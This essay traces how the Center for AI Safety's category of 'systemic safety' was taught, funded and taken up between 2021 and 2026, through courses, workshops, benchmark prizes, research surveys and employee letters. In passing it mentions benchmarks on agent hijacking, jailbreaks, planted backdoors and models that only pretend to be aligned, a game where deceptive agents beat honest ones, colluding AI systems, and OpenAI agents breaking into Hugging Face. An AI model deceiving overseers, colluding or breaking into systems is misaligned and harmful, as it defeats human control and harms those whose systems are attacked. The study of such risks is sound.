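Hendrycks restored the fourth area, systemic safety, in May 2023, when he summarized the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. He opened with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice in five months and killed 346 people. Hendrycks and colleagues blame Boeing for unsafe design choices and for pressuring inspectors so that the plane would reach the market sooner. This example concerns competition and a weak organization, but the summary's two research directions for systemic safety are machine learning for computer security and for better-informed decisions. Neither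 would have done much to help inspectors under pressure from Boeing. The summary also lists 17 example projects across the other three areas, but only the two directions for systemic safety.

The overview, written for a wider audience, followed a month later. In its summary, Hendrycks and colleagues called the problems of rogue AI more technical than those of the other three sources of risk, and they mentioned research directions only for rogue AI.

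The race chapter contains one technical project, AI for cyberdefense, but a machine-learning researcher looking for something to work on would naturally have turned to the chapter on rogue AI. Hendrycks and colleagues told a much larger public than in 2021 how dangerous the surroundings of AI systems were, but they left most of the solutions to governments and executives.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside also posted their overview, *Catastrophic Risks from AI*, as a series on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), a review of the Center's year, lists the overview under conceptual research, along with the paper on natural selection. It lists papers on attacking and controlling language models separately, under technical research.

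### The course and the textbook

The Center's main attempt to teach working researchers was Introduction to ML Safety, an online course it opened in 2022 after Hendrycks spent about eight months on it. Students need to know deep learning already, and they get lectures, readings, written homework and programming exercises. The Center left out any topic that didn't yet have an experimental machine-learning component, even if people worried about existential risk thought it valuable.

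That rule limited how much the course could teach about structural causes, because it's hard to study a treaty or a company's board by training a model. Three of the 23 lectures in the original outline came under systemic safety, the same number as alignment. They covered improving institutions' decisions, defending computers, and getting AI systems to cooperate. Another three, near the start, taught students to divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, to compare theories of how accidents happen, and to think about extreme events without precedent. Together, the systemic safety and risk lectures meant that about a quarter of the course covered more than the model, a respectable share for a technical course.

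Systemic safety was the only one of the course's seven parts for which the outline gave no assignment. Students of monitoring, for example, wrote programs to detect anomalies and to find Trojans, which are hidden functions that an attacker has planted in a model. No exercise had students work out why nobody had acted on a warning about a Trojan. The Center said the systemic part was about social factors, including safety culture, but none of the part's three lectures was about safety culture.

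The Center first tried the course on students in a summer program. It then ran the eight-week *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)* from February 20 to April 21 and announced another run, starting June 12, in *Intro to ML Safety Virtual Program*. Both listed systemic safety as a topic. The Center for AI Safety says its two online cohorts of 2023 introduced about 100 students, researchers and engineers to the field. That is a decent number for a course with homework, though roughly 300 researchers came to each of two ML safety social events the Center helped organize at large conferences that year.

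Other newcomers started with AGI Safety Fundamentals, a more conceptual course that Richard Ngo designed and that had taught hundreds of people by 2022. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that grew out of this program, later taught alignment and governance as separate courses. Dafoe had separated the two subjects in the same way in 2018, and the split made race dynamics mainly a subject for governance students.

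Hendrycks's 2024 textbook has much more on structural causes, with whole chapters on safety engineering, complex systems and collective action problems, in which people who would all gain from cooperating fail to do so. Another chapter repeats the four categories of the 2023 overview. Hendrycks kept the descriptions of the AI race and organizational risks almost word for word, but softened the one for rogue AIs from agents "far more intelligent than humans" to systems that "may outperform humans in many tasks".

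The textbook also has a free online course. *CAIS Field Building*, a list of the Center for AI Safety's projects, describes both as a "non-technical introduction" and lists the ML safety course separately as a resource for people who want to study ML safety. The Center put most of its material on accidents, competition and institutions in the textbook, but a deep-learning student has little reason to pick up a book described as non-technical. Hendrycks and Mazeika had argued in 2022 that machine-learning researchers in particular ought to know safety engineering.

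### The 2022 workshop

Workshops are small meetings on one subject, attached to a large conference, and researchers can present unfinished papers at them. NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* took place online on December 9, 2022. Hendrycks organized it with Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song and two of his co-authors from 2021, Steinhardt and Carlini. Its call for papers gave systemic safety as much prominence as the other three areas.

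The description of the area varied with the audience. For the conference, the organizers wrote about using machine learning to address "broader risks related to how ML systems are handled", such as cyberattacks, and about improving public servants' decisions. Hendrycks, posting as Dan H on the Effective Altruism Forum, called these "broader governance risks" when he advertised the workshop there. "Governance" is the more ambitious word, but the examples were again cyberdefense, cooperative AI and better reasoning.

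Most of the invited speakers talked about the model itself, with titles on unfamiliar data, trustworthy learning, robots that share people's concepts, and editing what a model knows. David Krueger, who in 2020 had written with Critch about development races, spoke about how designers come to give a system the wrong goal.

More than two dozen posters dealt with attacks on models, poisoned training data or unfamiliar inputs. At least five came near systemic safety:

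- One team examined how researchers had evaluated more than 100 methods of detecting malware, and found that they often used datasets and measures that made comparison unreliable.
- Another attacked a malware detector that used the same kind of neural network as modern language models. The attacks fooled it 23.9 percent of the time, and the team's defenses cut that rate in half.
- A third applied a hazard analysis from Leveson's school of safety engineering to the databases that many American states use to monitor drug prescriptions, several of which rely on a machine-learned risk score for patients.
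- A fourth built a game in which AI agents must cooperate but can betray one another. Deceptive agents did better than honest ones.
- The last adapted a mathematical model of controversy to measure how far the goals of people, AI systems, companies and countries conflict.

The official definition of systemic safety calls for *using* machine learning, so it easily covers the two malware papers, even though people had been building malware detectors for years without thinking of AI safety. It fits the study of the prescription databases and the model of conflicting goals less well because neither offers a machine-learning tool, although both are much closer to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by structure. The workshop accepted them anyway, so the definition didn't exclude structural work in practice, but it directed researchers to look for tools first.

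According to Dan H, the workshop also offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for papers that explained how their work related to existential risk. The second prize closely resembled the questionnaire that Hendrycks and Mazeika had proposed earlier that year. It rewarded authors for adding an analysis to a paper they already planned to write. This is probably the easiest way to get busy researchers to consider institutions, but authors could also meet the requirement with a few paragraphs at the end.

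### What the prizes paid for

In 2022 the Center also announced at least $100,000, and possibly as much as $500,000, in prizes for benchmark ideas in robustness, monitoring, alignment and Safety Applications. Safety Applications was a new name for systemic safety, with the same definition the workshop had used and with cybersecurity and forecasting as examples.

Schellaert (2022), in *What's Happening in AI Evaluation (Before the End of the Year)*, told a mailing list about this competition on November 3 and called it SafeBench. The funding was to come through the Future Fund, a charity that depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt eight days later, and the Center canceled the competition, apparently because it had lost the funding.

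The Center tried again in March 2024 with *$250K in Prizes*, this time with money from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of Eric Schmidt. Schmidt later wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks. The fourth area was still Safety Applications. Entrants had to separate safety clearly from general capabilities. A few months later, Ren and colleagues found that many existing benchmarks lacked this separation.

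| Where the area appeared | Name | Examples of its contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ML safety course, 2022 | Systemic Safety | Decision-making, cyberdefense, cooperative AI |
| NeurIPS workshop, 2022 | Systemic Safety | Cyberattacks, cooperation, public servants' decisions |
| First benchmark competition, 2022 | Safety Applications | Cybersecurity, forecasting |
| Second benchmark competition, 2024 | Safety Applications | None given |

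A copy of the website that hosts the competition, stored by Longterm Wiki in March 2026, still used the old name, Systemic Safety, for one of the four areas of ML safety. "Safety Applications" is easier to understand, but it suggests useful products and drops the idea that a hazard can lie in the system around a model.

Nearly 100 entries came in, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* names the eight winners. Three received $50,000 each and five received $20,000 each:

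| Benchmark | What it tests | Prize |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench | Skill at 40 professional hacking exercises | $50,000 |
| AgentDojo | Whether outside text can hijack an AI agent | $50,000 |
| BackdoorLLM | Planted backdoors in language models | $50,000 |
| CVE-Bench | Ability to exploit 40 serious flaws in real web software | $20,000 |
| JailBreakV | Resistance to prompts that bypass a model's safeguards | $20,000 |
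| Poser | Ways of detecting a model that only pretends to be aligned | $20,000 |
| SAD | What a model knows about itself and its situation | $20,000 |
| BioLP-bench | Ability to find errors in biology lab instructions | $20,000 |

The Center doesn't say which area each winner entered. Cybench and CVE-Bench come closest to the cybersecurity part of systemic safety, and together they won $70,000, or 28 percent of the prize money. But they measure how well a model attacks, whereas the 2021 paper called for machine learning that helps defenders. Such tests are useful before a model is released, and the American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic were already using Cybench. The tests are also risky to run, as the accidents of 2026 showed.

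None of the winners tests forecasting, cooperation between AI systems or the quality of an institution's decisions. This may reflect the scoring rather than a lack of interest among the judges, who rated entries partly on how easily others could evaluate the measurements. It is much easier to measure whether a model broke into a server than whether it improved a ministry's decisions. Benchmark prizes are therefore poorly suited to structural problems, even when the rules leave room for them.

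Forecasting, the part of systemic safety that most resembled an ordinary machine-learning task, had its own competition. In 2022 researchers released Autocast, a benchmark of questions about future events, such as whether North Korea would launch a long-range missile before the end of the year. The organizers advertised $625,000 in prizes for improving performance on it, two and a half times what SafeBench later paid. They presented forecasting as a way to help institutions make decisions, which was one of the two original projects of 2021.

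### Support outside machine learning

The people the Center paid to study institutions and society were mostly not machine-learning researchers. In 2023 it hosted a dozen academic philosophers for seven months, and it credits them with 21 papers on subjects such as power-seeking AI and the moral status of AI agents. It also held a three-day workshop for 20 lawyers, policy researchers and policymakers, some of whom later founded a consortium of legal academics. More recently it has offered a three-month fellowship on the effects of advanced AI on society and on the institutions and policies that might help.

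The Center for AI Safety supported technical researchers by giving them computing power. By November 2023, about 200 people were using its free cluster for 63 projects, which had produced 32 papers. Of the labs that answered a survey, 70 percent said their project would have been impossible at the same scale without the cluster. Researchers studying competition between AI companies have little need for a computing cluster, so this support went to research on models.

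The 2021 paper had listed the surroundings of AI among the problems for machine-learning researchers, but the Center's spending moved much of the subject back from safety to governance, as Dafoe had distinguished them. There's a good case for this division of labor, because lawyers know more about liability than people who train neural networks, and philosophers can work on structural questions without learning to code.

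### What others took the term to mean

Papers that cite the 2021 list describe its fourth area, systemic safety, differently. Gavin Leech and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, present it in terms of software security and formal methods, which are ways of proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes it as the safety of the larger context in which people use AI.

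Each reading has support in the original. Hendrycks and his co-authors justified the area by saying that AI systems are more likely to fail or be misdirected when their surroundings are insecure or turbulent, and then proposed computer security as one of two projects. Leech and colleagues adopted the project, while the DeepMind-led group adopted the justification. Formal methods go a little beyond the 2021 proposal, which was to use machine learning to defend computers. The broader reading is closer to structural risk but gives a programmer less idea of what to work on. The narrower one is easy to act on, but a person could follow it for years without considering why companies rush out software.

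The British government uses a similar term, "systemic AI safety", to mean something else. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, it announced up to £8.5 million in grants for research on the subject. The AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, opened the first round that October, with £4 million for about 20 projects at up to £200,000 each. The grants were for studying how to protect society from threats such as deepfakes and cyberattacks as AI spreads, and how to make AI safe in important sectors such as health care and energy.

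The shared word "systemic" doesn't show that the Institute took the idea from Hendrycks, because the word is common in safety engineering and finance, and the purposes differ. Hendrycks and his co-authors mostly asked how machine learning could improve the surroundings of AI systems. The British grants fund research on how AI will affect hospitals, power grids and public debate, and how these can adapt, which social scientists can study as well as programmers can. A research group studying how hospital staff come to rely too much on an AI system would easily suit the British program, but would have had trouble fitting into the Center's benchmark competitions.

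## Whether technical researchers took up structural questions

Courses, prizes and grants show what the Center and others offered researchers, but not what researchers did with it. Citations aren't conclusive either, since a paper can cite a list of risks in its introduction and then be about something else.

A better test is whether a paper studies competition or an organization as a cause of harm. A study of whether AI companies test less when a rival is about to release a model would pass, as would a method for rival companies to check whether the others have slowed down. An improved malware detector would not pass, although it fits the official definition of systemic safety. Nor would a paper on deceptive models that mentions the AI race only in its first paragraph.

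This test is stricter than the one Hendrycks and his co-authors set in 2021. They asked machine-learning researchers for tools to improve the environment in which AI systems operate, so the malware detector is a success by their standard.

### Counts of safety research

Several teams have sorted AI safety research or AI risks by subject. None set out to count structural work, and how much of it appears in their results depends heavily on their rules for what to include.

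In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, dated January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large preprint server, and assigned each paper to the one approach that fitted it best.

| Approach | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
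| Interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 |
| Building misaligned models on purpose to study them | 1 |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 |
| Controlling AI systems that developers don't trust | 0 |

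Human feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers, and none of the papers in the table concern competition or organizations. The table could hardly have included such papers, because Delaney and colleagues left out "systemic AI safety" and technical work in support of governance, which they list among other kinds of potentially valuable research. They call the revised 2021 paper influential, and it was one of the seven main sources they used to draw up their approaches. They did look for papers on interacting AI systems and found none. That doesn't prove companies neglected the subject, since DeepMind had published on how AI agents interact in general, and companies don't publish all their safety research.

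Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, used a much larger and more academic sample of 383 papers. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work and followed citations from 11 influential papers to find more. They identified eight types of risk, all concerning the AI system itself. The largest group of papers deals with noisy data and outliers, and the other types include attacks on models, unsafe exploration and a lack of monitoring.

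Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want to show that AI safety continues a long tradition of safety engineering and covers more than worries about extinction. Their results support this for the engineering of components and control systems. Leveson's part of that tradition, which looks at managers and regulators as well as machines, is missing from their eight types. Their selection rules may partly explain the gap. They excluded any paper whose stated motivation didn't include a clear need for safe AI algorithms, which would probably have ruled out a study of safety culture at an AI company. They also excluded forum posts and most preprints, where much of the work in this field first appears. They finished searching on November 1, 2023, little more than four months after the overview came out, so their sample provides almost no evidence about its effect.

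A third count covers lists of risks rather than research. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathers documents that classify AI risks and sorts those risks into 24 subdomains. The March 2026 edition covers 74 documents and 1,725 risks.

| Subdomain | Share of documents | Share of risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 5% |
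| AI that pursues its own goals | 49% | 7% |
| Governance failure | 27% | 4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% |
| Risks from interacting AI systems | 7% | 3% |

"Competitive dynamics" means races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems. About a fifth of the documents mention it, usually in an entry or two. The 1 percent doesn't measure importance, because Slattery and colleagues didn't try to record how likely or severe each risk is. One reviewer coded each risk, and the team hasn't yet tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way.

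Slattery and colleagues' method also tends to miss causes that work through other causes. Their database includes a 2022 paper by Hendrycks, with entries that match the eight hazards in the X-risk analysis, such as weaponization and deception. None of those entries is for competition, although Hendrycks and Mazeika had included competition pressures in their list of systemic factors. Slattery and colleagues were extracting risks, and they apparently didn't count a condition that makes many risks more likely as a risk itself.

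The survey closest to the daily work of technical safety researchers is the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*, which Arb Research publishes every year. The 2025 edition covers the twelve months to November 30, 2025. According to its *Methodology*, it sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 research agendas. The survey team then guessed which of 13 core problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. The problems come from a 2023 list by a researcher known as davidad, and number 11, "Someone else will deploy unsafe superintelligence first", describes the AI race.

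Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* lists three agendas that address the race problem, compared with 29 for goals that generalize badly to new situations, 26 for AI that could fool its supervisors and 24 for the difficulty of specifying human values. An agenda can count toward several problems. Of the 128 matches between agendas and problems, 2 percent involve the race problem.

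At least one of the three would fail the test above. It aims to keep further training from easily removing the safeguards in open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. That would help if a careless or hostile group got hold of such a model, but the work is on the model and doesn't try to change the race.

The survey also leaves out policy, strategy, indirect risk, automated cybersecurity and most work on restraining AI capabilities, so it excludes the political and technical halves of systemic safety. It also has errors. In the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a member of one listed group complained that the group's entry gave made-up paper titles, apparently generated by a language model. The totals are probably accurate enough to establish a gap as large as 3 versus 29, but not to support finer comparisons.

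### Competition on the standard lists

One reading of this record is that the Center's categories kept attention on structural causes while lawmakers were focusing on individual models. The EU's AI Act and California's failed SB 1047 both put duties on companies, but someone who learned about AI risk from these texts would learn to ask how dangerous a particular model is, and testing a model does not reveal whether its developer rushed.

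The risk repository is good evidence for this reading. Slattery and colleagues began with a 2022 classification of risks from language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. When they tried to fit risks from other sources into it, one of the most common gaps was the lack of a suitable category for races between developers. They added a subdomain for these races, and their description of it cites the overview at four of the seven points where it gives a source. They recommend that companies use the 24 subdomains as a checklist when reviewing a design, so a product manager could come across the Center's account of competition without having heard of the Center.

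By November 2025 the overview had 225 citations on Google Scholar, making it the ninth most cited document in the repository. The most cited, an earlier paper by Weidinger, had 1,106.

If the overview led others to add competition to their lists, though, lists published after it should mention competition more often. Slattery and colleagues publish a table of which subdomains each document covers, and sorting it by year gives a rough check.

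| Year of document | Documents | Mention competitive dynamics | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016–2022 | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 2023 | 25 | 4 | 16% |
| 2024–2025 | 31 | 7 | 23% |

The share of documents that mention competition barely changes. If documents from 2024 and 2025 had mentioned it at the earlier rate, about six would have done so instead of seven. A moderate effect could easily go unnoticed in numbers this small, but there's no sign of a large one. Three documents had listed competition by 2022, so the idea was reaching such lists before the Center wrote for a wide audience. The overview is one of the four documents from 2023 that mention competition. The table leaves out two documents that contain no risks Slattery and colleagues could code, and its total of 14 documents is 19 percent, slightly below the 21 percent they report.

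The share might have fallen without the overview, as more people wrote about chatbots and fewer about geopolitics. That is what "kept alive" would mean. A flat share is compatible with this explanation, but the table can't confirm it.

The repository covers organizational risk, the Center's other structural category, less well than the AI race. None of its 24 subdomains is about organizations that fail from within. The nearest is governance failure, which mostly concerns regulators who can't keep up and courts that can't assign blame. The repository also classifies risks by cause, starting from the same 2016 taxonomy by Yampolskiy that gave the overview its labels. That taxonomy had a category for dangers that come from the environment, which the overview used for the AI race. In the repository's final version, the cause is a human, an AI system or "other", so a race has to go under the humans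 who take part in it or under "other". Zwetsloot and Dafoe had written their essay against this way of classifying risks.

### Research that stayed the same

A less flattering reading is that the Center turned structural causes into engineering tasks for researchers and explanations for the public, while what researchers studied hardly changed. The strongest evidence for this reading is how surveys of the field define its scope. Delaney and colleagues knew the 2021 proposal well but left it outside their subject, and a year later the *Shallow Review* did much the same with resilience and indirect risk. Both surveys therefore leave out the surroundings of AI, which Hendrycks and his co-authors had listed as one of four problems within machine-learning safety.

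Some researchers seem to see work on the AI race as outside technical AI safety. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, one researcher said his work on collective intelligence was aimed directly at the problem of someone else deploying unsafe superintelligence first, but was "not really" technical AI safety.

The main weakness of this evidence is that surveys that exclude a subject can't show that nobody studies it. The exclusions may also reflect a sensible division of labor, since a reader of the *Shallow Review* wants to know what is happening in interpretability and may get news about treaties elsewhere.

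Commercial incentives are also a simpler explanation for the pattern at the companies, and they have little to do with taxonomies. Delaney and colleagues considered three commercial reasons for a company to do safety research: improving its reputation, complying with regulations and making its products more useful. Training on human feedback, the largest group in their table, helps with all three to some extent. They didn't apply these incentives to research on competition, but a paper showing that OpenAI tested less when Anthropic was about to release a model wouldn't improve OpenAI's products and might damage its reputation. Unless a regulator asked for it, no one at the company would have a commercial reason to write it.

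Technical researchers did raise structural questions about research on interacting AI systems, and expected that research to progress slowly without money from governments, charities or universities. If commercial incentives decide what the leading companies study, a better list in 2021 would have made little difference to their research, and the Center's categories would have failed for a structural reason.

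The academic papers need another explanation, since most professors don't sell AI products. Academics may study models because they are easy to experiment on. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* team admits that its review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things people can already write a paper about. The *Evals* section of the 2025 edition lists 34 papers on measuring models' capabilities and 13 on how well they work alone. A researcher who wanted to measure how an AI race affects testing would need records that companies keep private.

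### Work with other roots

Some technical researchers took up structural questions. A third reading is that they mostly got these questions from other sources. Two long papers from early 2025 are the best test of this reading.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system seizes control and no company or machine intends that outcome. Economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well, they say, partly because these systems need people to work, buy, vote, fight and create. As AI replaces people in these roles, the systems need them less. People can still vote and choose what to buy, but those forms of control get weaker too. The losses reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence laws, which can then make it harder for people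 to regain economic power.

This paper easily meets the test because it treats competition and institutions as the causes and examines how they would work. Krueger, who wrote with Critch in 2020, is a co-author.

The Center appears in the paper's discussion of earlier work on AI risk. Kulveit and colleagues cite Hendrycks's 2023 paper on natural selection for the claim that evolution tends to favor selfish species, probably including future AIs, and that this could lead to human extinction. In the same passage they cite Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who warned in 2019 of a "slow-rolling catastrophe" as machine learning pursues whatever people can measure. They also cite Critch and Krueger's 2020 report. They single out a taxonomy by Critch and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, as the precedent that matches their own scenario. It describes institutions gradually handing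 control to AI because competition rewards those that automate and trade with other automated firms. Critch and Russell published it in June 2023, the same month as the overview.

The Center therefore had a real but limited influence on Kulveit and colleagues. In that passage they took only the evolutionary argument from Hendrycks. The closest precursor to their scenario came from Critch, whose work on the subject predates every text in the Center's series.

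In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues study what can go wrong when many AI systems deal with one another. They describe three kinds of failure:

- **Miscoordination.** The systems share a goal but choose incompatible ways of pursuing it. In one example, driving models had learned either American or Indian customs for making way for emergency vehicles. They wanted to clear a path, and they blocked it in 77.5 percent of scenarios.
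- **Conflict.** Systems with different goals compete in harmful ways, for instance by escalating a military crisis.
- **Collusion.** Systems cooperate when people don't want them to. One of the case studies is about pricing algorithms in the German retail gasoline market.

The paper also discusses seven conditions that make these failures more likely, including selection pressures, a lack of trust and feedback loops. The failures can occur even if each system is safe by itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe similarly described how rival states could stumble into war even if every machine worked as designed, but most of the actors in this paper are machines. The paper takes up structural questions when it discusses markets or arms races, but not when it discusses two badly matched driving models.

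Hammond and colleagues mention the overview's four categories in their discussion of related work. They observe that the overview explains risks among many actors mostly in terms of evolution and largely covers competition between firms or states. They see it as a related account that leaves a gap, much as Critch and Krueger had seen *Concrete Problems*. They call Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda on cooperation and conflict highly relevant. Clifton is one of their co-authors, and his agenda also predates the 2021 list.

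The repository is consistent with this account. Five of its documents cover risks from interacting AI systems, all from 2024 or 2025. None of the 41 earlier documents covers these risks, although Hendrycks and Woodside had added cooperative AI to systemic safety in 2022. The 2025 *Shallow Review* has a new section for agendas that focus primarily on multiple agents, and its lists of researchers include Critch, Hammond and Kulveit.

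The weak point of this reading is the idea that the Center and Kulveit's group have separate roots. They share a source in Critch and Krueger, whom the 2021 paper credited. The overview's earlier description of companies that automate to keep up may also have made readers more willing to take gradual disempowerment seriously, an influence that reference lists wouldn't show.

This work has grown enough to attract critics. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) examines the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and another by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who also co-wrote the review of 383 papers. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, AI slowly erodes economic and political systems until a collapse becomes more likely. The paper points out that gradual scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The point is fair, because in 2026 more than a thousand people in the industry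 asked for the means to interrupt AI progress.

### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day, and the total later reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival company.

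The letter's signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Automated AI development means using AI to build better AI. The signatories weren't yet asking anyone to slow down. The tools are for slowing AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

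The request makes most sense as a response to competition, because a company can slow its own work without new tools and needs government help only if it wants its rivals to slow down too. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* describes the request as one for a verifiable brake. Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma lack such verification, and Axios made the same comparison in its 2026 headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

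The letter's text doesn't show that the Center influenced it, though Hendrycks and colleagues had told people for three years that competition was the most likely route to disaster. The letter is a single sentence long, as Notebookcheck reports, and it gives almost no reasons, sets out no theory of risk and refers to no taxonomy. The same request could have come from a reader of Dafoe's 2018 agenda, or from an engineer who had read none of this literature and had noticed how fast the competitors were moving.

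The immediate cause seems to have been OpenAI's announcement a week earlier that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios reports that Sam Altman, who had been a leading advocate of going faster, called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The accident seems to have had more influence in a week than the lists had in several years, though the lists may have helped people decide what to ask for once they were frightened.

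Commentators supplied some of the missing reasoning. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argued that pacing AI development would require cooperation between companies and eventually between governments, and that it would be too late to start preparing when the need arose. He quotes a statement in which OpenAI endorsed the letter and said that AI might one day speed up AI development so much that the world would have to pace it.

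In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika made the same argument for preparing early, writing that researchers should have methods tested and ready for a crisis. If machine-learning researchers had taken up structural questions on a large scale after 2021, they might have built something like a verifiable brake by 2026. Instead, more than a thousand insiders were asking the government to help develop one. This is some of the best evidence that research didn't change, though it isn't conclusive. Delaney and colleagues mention a separate field, technical AI governance, which uses technical methods to support rules and agreements. Some of the groundwork may exist there, and the signatories may have wanted the government to pay for the rest and enforce its use.

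The signatories also had their own interests. A brake that Washington helps to design would bind the leaders' competitors too. Their views on competition also differed. A few days before the letter, other companies had published one in defense of open-weight models. Anthropic didn't sign it and responded three days later with its own position. In it, according to Willison, Amodei repeated his warning about authoritarian governments building "AI models that are more powerful than those built by the US". He could consistently believe both that the United States must stay ahead and that everyone should be able to slow down together, but the first belief drives the race in the overview's military example.

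An earlier protest is a clearer case of employees reacting to competition between their companies. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company wouldn't let the military use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had refused. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged them to resist, under the slogan "We Will Not Be Divided".

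The slogan sums up a race to the bottom well. One company's refusal changes little if its rival accepts, so the employees tried to get the rivals to refuse too. They were acting on a structural idea, and as far as the letter shows, they didn't need research to reach it.

### Telling the readings apart

The letters show that people at AI companies understood competition in 2026, but not where that understanding came from. They are consistent with all three readings. Other evidence could distinguish between the readings, and some of it would be easy to collect.

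Seven documents in the repository from 2024 and 2025 mention competition, including a Chinese standards committee's framework and several academic surveys. A reader could check what each one cites for it. If most cite the overview, the Center was supplying the idea to later lists even though the overall share stayed flat. If they cite Dafoe, Critch, or nobody, the lists would probably have looked much the same without the overview.

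A useful count of research papers would apply Delaney and colleagues' method with wider rules that include systemic safety and technical governance, but nobody seems to have done one. The count would have to cover the years before and after 2021, and separate papers that cite the Center's categories from papers that study what the categories describe. If the share of structural papers rose after 2021, and rose more among authors who cite the Center, the idea that research stayed the same would be hard to defend.

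It would also help to ask students who took the Center's online course whether they went on to study competition or organizations, and what they would have studied otherwise. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" could say what they had read. Many would misremember, but answers such as "the Hugging Face report" and "a textbook chapter on collective action" would suggest different influences.

Who designs the tools will also be evidence. If machine-learning researchers at the companies publish designs for a verifiable brake, technical people will have done structural research, whatever their motives. If lawyers and government agencies do the work while the researchers return to interpretability, the division that Dafoe described in 2018 will have persisted.

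Structural research would almost certainly have existed even if Hendrycks and his co-authors had written only about models. Dafoe's agenda, Clifton's, and the report by Critch and Krueger all came first, and Critch and his colleagues kept publishing. The research might have had fewer readers among machine-learning researchers, because none of those earlier texts was a short list of problems with authors from Google and OpenAI. This is hard to test because researchers anywhere could download the same papers, so there's no comparison group. The closest substitute may be to look at how long fields without such a list took to study more than the technology itself, as computer security did when it began to study the incentives of software companies.
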